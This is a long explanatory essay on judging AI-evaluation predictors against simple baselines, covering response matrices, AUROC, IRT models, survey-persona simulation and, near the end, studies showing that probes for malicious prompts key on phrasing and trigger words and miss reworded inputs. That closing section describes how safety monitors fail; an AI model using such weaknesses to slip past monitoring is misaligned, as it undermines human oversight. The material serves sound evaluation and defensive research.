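# How strong a simple baseline must be before a gain in AI evaluation counts

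## What a baseline comparison is meant to show

A baseline is a simple method that researchers run on the same data as a more elaborate one to find out how much the added complexity helps. In AI evaluation, these methods are often predictors. A predictor takes an input, such as an exam question or a programming task, and returns a score or probability for what an AI model will do with it, like answering correctly, finishing the task, lying or doing harm. Lie detectors for language models are predictors, and so are forecasts of how next year's model will do on a test.

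The plainest reason to predict an evaluation result is that running the evaluation costs money. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives $350 to $500 as the average price of running one coding agent (a language model with tools for working on a codebase) through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects. Prediction is also useful when there are no results yet, as with a newly released agent or the tasks in a draft benchmark. The same problem has higher stakes in early warning, where a developer wants to know before release, and preferably before training, whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous. In monitoring, the model is already in use, and a detector has to score each conversation as it happens because people cannot read them all.

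### A small response matrix

The data for most of this is a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item is one question, task or conversation on which someone recorded the model's behaviour. Suppose models A, B and C are older, D is new, and each cell contains 1 for success or 0 for failure.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
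| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A predictor may learn from the rows for A, B and C, which are the training data. The evaluator uses the row for D, the held-out data, only for scoring. Without that split, a predictor could score perfectly by memorising the whole table, even if it couldn't predict anything about the next model.

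A very simple predictor scores each item by the share of older models that solved it. The five scores are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. AUROC, a common measure of how well such scores match the outcomes, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Model D solved items 1, 2 and 4 and failed items 3 and 5, which makes six pairs of one solved and one failed item. The solved item scores higher in four pairs, ties in one (items 2 and 3) and scores lower in one (items 4 and 3). The AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75. A perfect ordering would get 1, and a predictor that gave every item the same score would get 0.5 because every pair would tie.

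AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by a hundred still gives 0.75, although the new numbers would be absurd as probabilities. It also depends on which pairs are counted. One baseline in Ge and colleagues' study gives an agent the same score on every task, its past success rate. This would yield an AUROC of 0.5 for any single agent. It reached 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified only because the pairs also compare strong agents with weak ones. A reader who saw only the 0.718 might wrongly conclude that the baseline contains information about which tasks are hard.

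### Four reference points

A score therefore needs to be compared with other scores. The lowest comes from the trivial predictor, which *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as one that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. It is meant to mark the worst performance that any predictive model should achieve. The simple baseline, which takes little compute and is easy to understand, scores higher, and the complex predictor ideally scores higher still. The highest score comes from a predictor whose training data included the answers to the held-out items. This predictor is useless for prediction, but its score shows roughly how well a method of that form could do with all the information about the items that it can represent.

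Ge and colleagues report the top three results in the table for several ways of holding out data. Where they tried several versions of their predictor, the table shows the best one. The 0.5 is the value of a constant score by definition.

| Held out | Trivial predictor | Simple baseline | Complex predictor | Fitted with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks of SWE-bench Verified | 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
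| Some agents on SWE-bench Verified | 0.5 | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| The whole of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |

The baselines here are averages of past results. The complex predictors use item response theory (IRT): they estimate the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, then convert the difference into a probability of success. For a task with no past results, they estimate the difficulty from the task's text and accompanying material.

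Ellington and colleagues propose a ratio for placing a baseline between its neighbours:

strength of the baseline = (baseline − trivial) / (complex − trivial)

A value of 0 means that the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means that it matches the complex one. The ratios for the three rows above are 0.64, 0.82 and 0.36. The margins over the baseline in the first and third rows are almost the same, 0.123 and 0.125, but the complex predictor closes 54% of the distance from the baseline to the upper bound with new tasks and only 37% with a new benchmark, where the remaining gap is large. Reporting only the margin would make the two results look alike.

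Ge and colleagues claim the upper bound only for methods based on IRT, so a predictor of another form could in principle exceed it.

### The inference and its premises

A paper that introduces a predictor typically reports that it scored higher than a baseline. People want to conclude that the predictor will help them foresee or detect what a model does. To draw that conclusion from the reported result, they need at least six premises.

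1. The baseline was the right kind. This fails if the researchers beat a constant score but left out a cheap rule, such as the length of the answer, that would have done as well as their predictor.
2. Somebody built the baseline with care. This fails if the researchers spent weeks adjusting their own predictor and ran the baseline once on its default settings.
3. Both sides had the same information. This fails if a probe (a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations) beats a method that sees only the transcript, since the credit may belong to the activations.
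4. The difference exceeds noise. This fails if another sample of the same number of items could easily have reversed the ranking.
5. The difference is large enough to change a decision. This fails if the evaluator would release, block or investigate exactly the same cases with either predictor.
6. The difference holds for new models and new behaviours. This fails if the predictor has picked up habits peculiar to the models in its training data.

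If one of the first three is false, the new predictor may still be the better one to use, but the mistake is about why it did better. That mistake can waste money, because a cheaper method with the same information or the same amount of tuning might have done just as well. If one of the last three is false, the predictor may be useless even if the comparison was fair.

In the coding-agent study, Ge and colleagues tested whether their margins over the baselines could be chance, correcting for the number of comparisons, so the fourth premise is reasonably well supported. The third is less secure, because their baseline for new tasks uses no information about the task, while their predictor reads the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the repository. On SWE-bench Verified, the baseline scores 0.718. A version of the predictor that represents only the problem statement as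 a numerical vector scores 0.755, and adding the solution raises this to 0.824. About two thirds of that version's margin therefore depends on access to the solution. A benchmark designer has the solution, so the advantage is legitimate for that use, but it wouldn't carry over to tasks that nobody has solved yet. On the sixth premise, the researchers say explicitly that their method cannot handle a language model absent from the training data, which is the case of most interest for early warning about the next model.

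### Where the worry came from

Doubts about whether elaborate prediction beats a simple baseline are much older than AI evaluation, and they were first about human judgment. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace them to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were for or against each man. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about 20 such comparisons, and by a later count the formula had done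 at least as well in all of them. In the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the formula did better in 64, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. They define "about equal" as a gap smaller than that between 50% and 60% correct.

Grove and Meehl's handling of unequal information is worth copying. In most of the studies, the clinician had all the information the formula had and more. Grove and Meehl kept these studies because they knew the bias favored the clinician. When the clinician still did no better than the formula, a lack of information could not explain the result. In the coding-agent comparison, the better-informed side won, so its extra information may explain part of the win.

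A simple baseline can outperform both expert judgment and a fitted model. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) put each variable on a common scale, chose its sign by prior judgment, and added the variables with equal weights instead of fitting the weights to data. For graduate students at Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings (though only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings), a cross-validated regression reached 0.38, and equal weights reached 0.48. Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies that Dawes tabulates, and beat cross-validated regression in three of the four that include one. The exception was the largest of those four, with 861 psychiatric patients, which had enough data for fitted weights to do better.

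Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's finding should be expected when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and evaluation is only on average. A response matrix of ones and zeros scored by AUROC fits these conditions closely, so results about parole boards may carry over to it. Monitoring fits them less well where a single missed case could matter more than the average.

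Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared C4, then a leading program for learning decision trees, with rules that look at a single attribute. The one-attribute rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate over 16 datasets, but only 3.1 points less accurate on 14 of them. On one of the other two, they got 67.6% correct against C4's 99.2%. Cohen (1995), in *Bounding Performance*, argued that such a rule serves as a control condition. If a new algorithm gets 86% and the simple rule gets nearly as much, the new idea adds perhaps two or three points. But Cohen used Holte's upper-bound variant, which picks the best single-attribute rule by looking at the test answers, and this made the simple rule look somewhat better than it was. The new idea added closer to six points over a rule that a user could actually have chosen.

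Two of the premises draw heavily on the work of the statistician David Hand. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) found that on ten randomly chosen datasets, linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, achieved between 85% and 100% of the improvement that the best published result made over guessing the most common class. Hand argued that the remaining improvement is so small that other uncertainties can outweigh it. One is the inventor's skill with their own method, which is the second premise. Another is change over time. Hand trained a decision tree and a linear rule on early customers of a British bank and applied both to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its advantage faded at around the 40,000th customer. The bank has to wait two years to learn who repaid a loan, so the tree would first have gone into service at about the time its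 advantage faded.

Hand acknowledges that the percentages can make the linear rule look better than it is. On an image-segmentation dataset, it captured 91% of the available improvement but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that hype about new methods does not show a lack of important progress. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances, and allowed that the ratio of errors might be the sensible measure for a task like reading zip codes, where he supposed the data hardly change. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, accepted most of Hand's case but pointed out that one can compare two classifiers across every combination of error costs and class frequencies, so uncertainty about these is no reason to dismiss a small difference. He advised starting with the simplest rule and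 moving to a more complex one only if the simpler one proves unacceptable. On the dataset where one attribute had failed so badly, adding a second level of questions raised accuracy from 66.1% to 86.9%.

The gap between baselines and published methods still varies as much as it did in Holte's data. Ellington and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from recent articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a deep-learning method. The median baseline achieved 95.5% of the published method's improvement over a trivial predictor. The baselines equalled or beat the published method on 12 tasks, but achieved less than half of its improvement on six.

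## Baselines built from averages over models and questions

The simplest baselines in AI evaluation use only the response matrix. If most earlier models failed a question, the next model will probably fail it too. A model that has solved most questions so far will probably solve most of the remaining ones. The first prediction uses a question's average score across models, and the second uses a model's average score across questions. The Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT, combines the two.

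### The formulas

Let y_ij be 1 if model i succeeded on item j and 0 if it failed. The model mean is the share of attempted items that a model solved:

m_i = (sum of y_ij over the items that model i attempted) / (number of those items)

The item mean is the share of models that solved an item:

q_j = (sum of y_ij over the models that attempted item j) / (number of those models)

With θ_i for the ability of model i and β_j for the difficulty of item j, the Rasch model is:

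P(y_ij = 1) = σ(θ_i − β_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Fitting this statistical model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. The chances depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes nothing, and whoever fits the model must choose a zero point. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the statistical model to results from 17 benchmarks for AI agents and set the average ability to zero. Like Ge and colleagues, they assume in advance that the values cluster around a centre. This keeps the estimates finite, since an item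 that every AI model solved would otherwise get a difficulty of minus infinity.

If every model has attempted every item, the Rasch model's estimate of an item's difficulty depends only on how many models solved it. Ranking the items for one model by Rasch probability therefore gives the same order as ranking them by item mean, and ranking the models by ability likewise gives the same order as ranking them by model mean. The Rasch model adds only a probability for each pair of model and item, which makes it possible to compare a strong model on a hard item with a weak model on an easy one.

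A Rasch fit adds more when the matrix has gaps. Suppose only strong models, with ability 2, have attempted item X, which has difficulty 1, and only weak models, with ability −1, have attempted item Y, which has difficulty 0. About 73% of the strong models solve X and about 27% of the weak ones solve Y. By item means, X looks much easier, although any given model has a better chance on Y. The Rasch fit can correct this as long as both groups have attempted some of the same other items.

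Tables of evaluation results normally have gaps. Krsteski and Meyer estimated the abilities of 502 agents and the difficulties of 7,266 tasks from 415,470 recorded outcomes, which can cover at most about 11% of the agent-task pairs. They warn that a direct search for the best-fitting values is fragile with data this uneven. An agent with few results gets a poor ability estimate, and the fit can compensate by shifting the difficulties of the tasks that agent attempted. Their own fit keeps a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty instead of settling on one too early.

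### What gaps do to a plain success rate

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, compared a plain success rate with a fitted difficulty on a matrix where only 51% of the cells had data. They wanted to estimate how long a task would take a skilled human, using only the record of which AI models solved it. Their version of IRT has a second parameter for each item, the discrimination a_i, which sets how sharply success depends on ability:

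P(y_ij = 1) = σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

Here i is the task, j is the model and b_i is the task's difficulty. The research organisation METR had published human completion times for 170 tasks. The logarithm of the human time for these tasks rose roughly linearly with the fitted difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. Liu and colleagues then used this line to estimate human times for tasks in other benchmarks.

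Their baseline skips the IRT fit and starts from the share r_i of models that solved the task. It passes this share through the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches values between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. Taking difficulty as the logit of the failure rate, a task that 90% of models solved gets −2.2, one that half of them solved gets 0, and one that 10% solved gets 2.2. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign, which does no harm because the line fitted to the human times absorbs it.)

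This baseline underestimated human times on SWE-bench Verified and, by a wide margin, on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The two-parameter model came within a factor of two of the recorded time on 92.3% of Cybench tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the baseline's underestimates to the heuristic not accounting for differences in capability between models, and their list of models supports this. METR's tasks have results from models ranging from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the nine models with results on Cybench came out later than all of these. A hard Cybench task that several strong models solved therefore has the same success rate as a short METR task, for the same reason that item X looked easier than item Y.

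They also deleted results at random to see how stable the fitted difficulties were. The new difficulties correlated 0.97 with the original ones after they removed half of the results, and 0.94 after they removed 70%. This suggests that random gaps have little effect, but the gaps in real data depend on when a model came out and who paid to run it.

None of this counts against using the success rate to predict whether an AI model will succeed, though Liu and colleagues did not use it that way. The logit preserves the order of the items, so their heuristic would predict success with exactly the same AUROC as the item mean.

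### Which average fits which test

An average can be computed only for a model or question that already has results, so the baselines an evaluator can use depend on which results are held out.

| What is new in the test | Model mean | Item mean | Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Available, but the same for every new item | Missing | Needs a difficulty from somewhere else |
| Models | Missing | Available | Needs an ability from somewhere else |
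| Single cells, with each model and item known from other cells | Available | Available | Usable as it stands |
| Models and items together | Missing | Missing | Needs both from somewhere else |

The item mean is the natural baseline for a new model on known items. In the next table, a new model attempts five items that three known models have already attempted.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
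|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Known model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known model 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item mean | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| New model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new model has the same results as model D in the earlier example, so there are again six pairs of a solved and a failed item. The solved item has the higher item mean in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the pair of items 4 and 3, where the solved item has the lower mean. The Rasch model would also get 0.83, whatever ability it assigned to the new model, because the ability shifts all five scores together without changing their order. A constant prediction gets 0.5.

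Now suppose that a complex predictor has an average AUROC of 0.80 over many new models, while the item means average 0.83 over the same models. Its developers could truthfully report a gain of 0.30 over a constant, even though the predictor does worse than taking the average of each column.

The item means must come from the known models only. If the evaluator included the new model's own answers, items 3 and 4 would both have a mean of 2/4, the one wrongly ordered pair would become a tie, and the AUROC would rise to 0.92. This leak is large with three known models but would be hard to notice with hundreds.

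New items have no item mean, but they usually come with a label such as a topic, code repository or benchmark name. The average success rate on older items with the same label is a possible substitute. It is still simple, and unlike the model mean, it can differ between new items.

### Scoring one model at a time or all models together

A predictor that gives a model the same score on every item gets an AUROC of 0.5 for that model, whatever the data. When the evaluator pools several models, the predictor can get a much higher AUROC, as the coding-agent baseline did with 0.718.

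In a simple example, a strong model has a past success rate of 0.8 and a weak one has 0.2, and each model's rate is used as its score on all five new items. The strong model solves four of the items and the weak model solves one. Pooling the results gives five successes and five failures, and therefore 25 pairs of a success and a failure. The scores rank 16 pairs correctly, those with a success by the strong model and a failure by the weak one. They rank one pair incorrectly, where the weak model succeeds and the strong one fails. The other eight pairs come from within one model, so their scores tie and each counts as half. The AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80, although the scores contain no information about the items.

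Krsteski and Meyer state the general rule. For a predictor that scores agent a on task t by ability minus predicted difficulty, the pooled AUROC is the probability that

θ_a − θ_a′ > β̂_t − β̂_t′

where the attempt by a on t succeeded, the attempt by a′ on t′ failed, and the hat marks a predicted difficulty. If every task gets the same predicted difficulty, the right side is zero and the AUROC measures only how often the successful attempt came from the abler agent. They then kept the fitted abilities and replaced the difficulties with progressively worse ones.

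| Difficulty given to each task | Pooled AUROC | Pairs of tasks within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average for the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same for all tasks | 0.715 | 0% |
| The fitted difficulties, shuffled among tasks | 0.610 | 50% |

A predictor can reach a respectable-looking pooled AUROC of 0.806 even though it can't tell any two tasks in the same benchmark apart. Shuffling the difficulties gives a lower score than leaving them out, because the shuffled values sometimes outweigh a real difference in ability. In the last column, Krsteski and Meyer count a tie as a mistake, so a constant prediction scores 0% rather than the 50% it would get if ties counted as half.

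The 0.937 in the first row measures how well the one-parameter fit reproduces the agent-task pairs it was fitted to, and it serves as an upper bound for the other rows. A held-out figure need not be much lower. When Ge and colleagues hid scattered results on SWE-bench Verified, their additive model predicted the hidden cells with an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.945 for an IRT model trained on all the results. But that was a single benchmark, and the larger matrix is mostly empty.

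Krsteski and Meyer standardised the difficulties within each benchmark and measured rank correlation to remove the effect of ability and of benchmark averages. Rank correlation is 0 for a useless ordering and 1 for a perfect one. Their full set of task features reached 0.399 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on a benchmark left out of training. Random numbers scored near zero. These correlations are well above chance, but they look much more modest than pooled AUROCs around 0.8.

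The fitted difficulty also includes whatever else made a task hard to pass. An OpenAI audit that Krsteski and Meyer cite found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 frequently failed tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One of the flawed tasks, whose description left out necessary information, had a success rate of 9%, although Krsteski and Meyer's features had predicted close to average difficulty. Another task, which the audit gives as an example of contamination (models having seen the material in training), had a success rate of 72% and was easier than the features suggested. An item mean would predict both outcomes well for the next model. Item means may therefore be strong partly because they record which items are broken or leaked. A complex predictor that reads only the task description is at a disadvantage on those items, however well it judges difficulty.

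### The baselines of 0.500 in *Beyond Scores*

The difference between pooled and per-model scoring explains why two of the baselines in *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the model's overall accuracy and a one-dimensional IRT model, got an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Zhang, Gong and colleagues labelled each question in three mathematics benchmarks with the abilities it requires, from a list of 35 that includes polynomials and error diagnosis. They estimated the strength of 41 language models on each ability, then used an unseen question's labels to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. In one test they held out 10% of a benchmark's questions, repeated this ten times, and reported AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89. In another they estimated the abilities on one benchmark and predicted the answers on a different one, and reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, although their results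 section puts the top of this range at 0.81.

An AUROC of exactly 0.5 is suspicious in real data, but here it follows from the set-up. Zhang and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each model. The overall-accuracy baseline gives a model the same prediction for every question, so all pairs of questions tie. The one-dimensional IRT model could in principle separate questions by difficulty, but unseen questions have no estimated difficulty, so they all received the default value of 0.5. Each model's predicted probability was therefore the same for every question, and all pairs tied again. The third baseline drew random probabilities, and its average AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.50 on the three benchmarks. The abstract fairly calls all three "trivial baselines".

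The result shows that the labels carry information about which questions a model will get right, but not that each model needs its own profile of 35 abilities. Questions on integral calculus may simply be harder than questions on arithmetic for all 41 models, in which case a label works as a rough measure of difficulty. A fairer baseline would use the same labels without the profiles, for instance by scoring an unseen question with the average success rate of all models on the other questions that share its labels. If that baseline also reached about 0.80, the profiles might still be useful for describing models, but they would not improve the prediction.

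### Two kinds of gain for coding agents

Ge and colleagues choose the baseline according to what they hold out. When they hold out tasks, the baseline is the agent's mean score on the training tasks, and when they hold out agents, it is the task's mean score over the training agents. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the tools and prompts it works through. In both tests they divide the tasks or agents into five parts, predict each part from the other four, and repeat this with 20 random divisions.

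For a new task, they first fit a Rasch model to the training tasks and then use a linear regression to predict difficulty from features of the task, including 15 ratings that mostly come from a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge a fix requires. For a new agent, they add an ability for the language model to an ability for the scaffold:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

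The next table adds benchmarks to the earlier results. Its last column gives the share of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound that the predictor closes. GSO tests making programs faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work in a computer terminal.

| Held out | Benchmark | Baseline | Best predictor | Upper bound | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
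| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 | 41% |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 | 35% |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 31% |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 | 80% |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 88% |

Ge and colleagues kept a held-out agent only if its language model and its scaffold had each appeared in the training data, so the held-out agents were new only as combinations of the two. This is one reason to be cautious about concluding that new agents are easier to predict than new tasks.

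The other reason is that the AUROCs are pooled across agents. For any one agent, the predictor ranks tasks by fitted difficulty. If every training agent attempted every task, the item means give the same ranking, and the two methods would get practically the same AUROC for that agent. The margin of 0.078 on SWE-bench Verified would then come almost entirely from comparisons between agents, where the item mean is at a disadvantage because it gives every agent the same score on a task.

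The five items from the earlier example show how large this effect can be. Suppose one new model solves items 1 to 4 and another solves only item 1. Using the item means as predictions gives an AUROC of 1 for the first model and 0.88 for the second, but only 0.78 when the two are pooled. If a predictor keeps the order of the items within each model but moves all the stronger model's scores above all the weaker model's, the pooled AUROC rises to 0.94. The increase comes only from separating the stronger model from the weaker one, because the predictor adds no information about which items either model will solve.

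So the 80% is a good result for predicting how capable a new pairing of model and scaffold will be overall. A good first guess at an agent's ability also reduces the number of items needed to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. The item means would probably do about as well for predicting which tasks the agent will fail.

With new tasks, by contrast, the fitted abilities rank the agents in much the same order as the model means do, so the margin of 0.123 comes from distinguishing between tasks. If each agent were scored separately, the baseline would fall to 0.5 and the margin would probably look larger, even with identical predictions.

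Ge and colleagues also tested scattered cells, where both averages exist, using the ordinary Rasch model as the baseline. Splitting an agent's ability into two parts did worse than the baseline by 0.001 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.005 on SWE-bench Pro, and matched it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They count the small loss as a success because the split version can handle new combinations and the ordinary one can't. But the simpler model is the better choice for filling gaps in an existing matrix.

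### When the item mean beats detailed personal data

The same baseline exposes a weakness in the large literature on using language models to predict people's survey answers. Researchers give a model a persona, meaning a description of a real person, and ask it how that person would answer a survey question. The response matrix then has people as rows and questions as columns. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on the method. Only six of those that applied it compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate it would be to predict each question's average answer for everyone.

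Ahn and colleagues compared language models with a simple baseline on four public datasets. The baseline predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers, using no personal information. It was more accurate than the language model on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on accuracy scales from 0 to 100. One of the models had received extra training on 170 social science experiments before it was tested on 40 others.

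To see what the personas contributed, they subtracted the average answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions, and measured how much of the remaining variation the predictions explained. In the Megastudy, a collection of 18 studies with the same pool of participants, the predictions explained 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic data and 4.44% with the full record of the person's earlier surveys. When they reassigned the predictions to other participants, the share fell to at most 0.036%. Richer personas therefore carried information about the individual, but too little to make up for the model's other errors. Its average prediction for a question correlated 0.77 with the average human answer, so it often got even the average answer wrong.

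Only part of the remaining variation is noise from people answering the same question differently at different times. In another of the datasets, 2,058 people answered some questions again about four weeks later, which allowed Ahn and colleagues to estimate how much of the variation was stable. The stable part made up 61.2% of the variation around the question averages, while the language model explained 5.28%. Of the 61.2 points, 6.4 came from some people giving generally higher answers than others, and 54.8 came from stable reactions of particular people to particular questions.

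The comparison is uneven because the item mean uses other people's answers to the same question, and most of the language models had none. Companies and researchers want simulated respondents partly for questions that nobody has answered yet, and those questions have no item mean. The result applies to the other common use, which is filling in some people's missing answers when others have already responded. For that use, the item mean is easy to compute and currently works better.

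The personas also contained more predictive information than the language model used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a penalised linear regression to the records behind the personas, training it for each question on other participants' answers. It explained 9.00% of the variation in the Megastudy and 15.35% in the repeated survey, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language model. They present this as a reference point rather than a fair contest, because the regression learned from answers to the question itself.

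Extra training on human answers did not close the gap. In the Megastudy, it widened the spread of the predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which made the simulated population look more realistic. But the share of variation the model recovered from people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points, and in the repeated survey from 5.67 to 0.52.

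## Baselines built from rules, surface features and plain questions

Item means can't serve as a baseline for live conversations, because each conversation is new. Simple baselines for a detector that scores these conversations must use the text. A rule-based baseline applies a stated rule or measures a surface feature, such as whether certain words appear or how long an answer is. A prompted baseline asks an ordinary language model with no extra training whether a transcript shows the behaviour the detector looks for.

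| Baseline | What it uses | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or n-gram classifier | Which words and short phrases occur | The detector learned only vocabulary |
| Answer length | The number of words | The detector learned only verbosity |
| Prompted baseline | The whole transcript | The behaviour was visible in the text all along |

A tie between a probe and a simple baseline is harder to interpret than a win. If a word count scores as well as the probe, vocabulary alone is enough to reach that score, so the score is not evidence that the probe detects anything deeper. The probe may still use something other than vocabulary, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. Finding out requires changing the text and checking whether the probe's output changes with it.

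### Word lists and n-gram classifiers

A word list flags every input that contains a listed word. An n-gram classifier learns from labelled examples which words and phrases matter and how much weight each should get. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "bomb" is a unigram and "a bomb" is a bigram. One common version, naive Bayes, adds up the evidence from each n-gram w:

score = log(P(malicious) / P(benign)) + sum over w of log(P(w | malicious) / P(w | benign))

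A positive score means the input is more likely to be malicious than benign. The method naively treats the n-grams as independent of each other within each class.

Suppose half the training prompts are malicious, which makes the first term zero. "Kill" is 40 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones, "Python" is ten times and "process" twice as common in benign ones, and all other words are equally common in both. For the question "How to kill a Python process", the ratios multiply to 40 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 2. The logarithm of 2 is positive, so the classifier flags this harmless programming question as malicious.

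### Malicious prompts and *False Sense of Security*

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts do any better than this. The paper was published in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics venue. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last layer's activations at the final token of each prompt. The malicious prompts came from seven public datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the benign ones mainly from four others, including the instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly.

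The probes were more than 98% accurate when trained and tested on the same pair of datasets, one malicious and one benign. Naive Bayes with unigrams or bigrams was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% on most pairs. The near tie is unsurprising because the malicious and benign prompts come from different collections, so a classifier can tell them apart by style. Even activations from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, gave 94% to 98% accuracy on the three models on which Wang and colleagues tested them.

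GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these cleaned prompts as benign. Across three models, four malicious datasets and two benign ones, the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the difference comes from the phrasing.

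Trigger words also affected the probes. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, like the Python question above, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

The table shows HarmBench accuracy, in percent, for the three models that went through all of these tests. The last row is a prompted baseline, in which the same models were asked whether the prompt was harmful.

| Test | Gemma-3-4b | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
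|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on HarmBench, original prompts | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Same probe, cleaned prompts | 24.5 | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| Same probe, cleaned and paraphrased prompts | 90.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Probe trained on another malicious dataset, original prompts | 29.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Model asked directly, original prompts | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.5 |

The probes classify most unfamiliar text as benign, as the fourth row shows, and that is the correct label for harmless prompts. Their high scores after paraphrasing therefore do not show that they recognised harmless content. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts would be a useful further test. If the probes classified those as benign too, phrasing would account for nearly everything they had learned.

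Every prompt in HarmBench is malicious, so the accuracy in the fourth row is just recall, the share of malicious prompts that the probe flagged. Low recall can result from a badly placed threshold even if the probe ranks malicious prompts above benign ones, but the results on Dolly make that explanation unlikely in many cases. Wang and colleagues trained probes for each of the seven models on two different malicious datasets, and in 9 of the 14 combinations the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of the benign Dolly prompts. One Gemma-3-27b probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench.

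Broader training data might reduce the collapse that Wang and colleagues found when they tested probes on new datasets. David and Fomin (2026, *Prompted to Discriminate*) trained probes on 12 of 13 safety benchmarks at a time and tested them on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, a plain probe reached an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, well above chance but far below the near-perfect scores within a dataset. David and Fomin work at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and they explicitly do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Their result suggests that the collapse is partly due to training on a single pair of datasets, as much of the earlier work did. Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes only on prompts from the training datasets, so we don't know whether a word count would have collapsed as badly on new ones.

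### Answer length and hallucination

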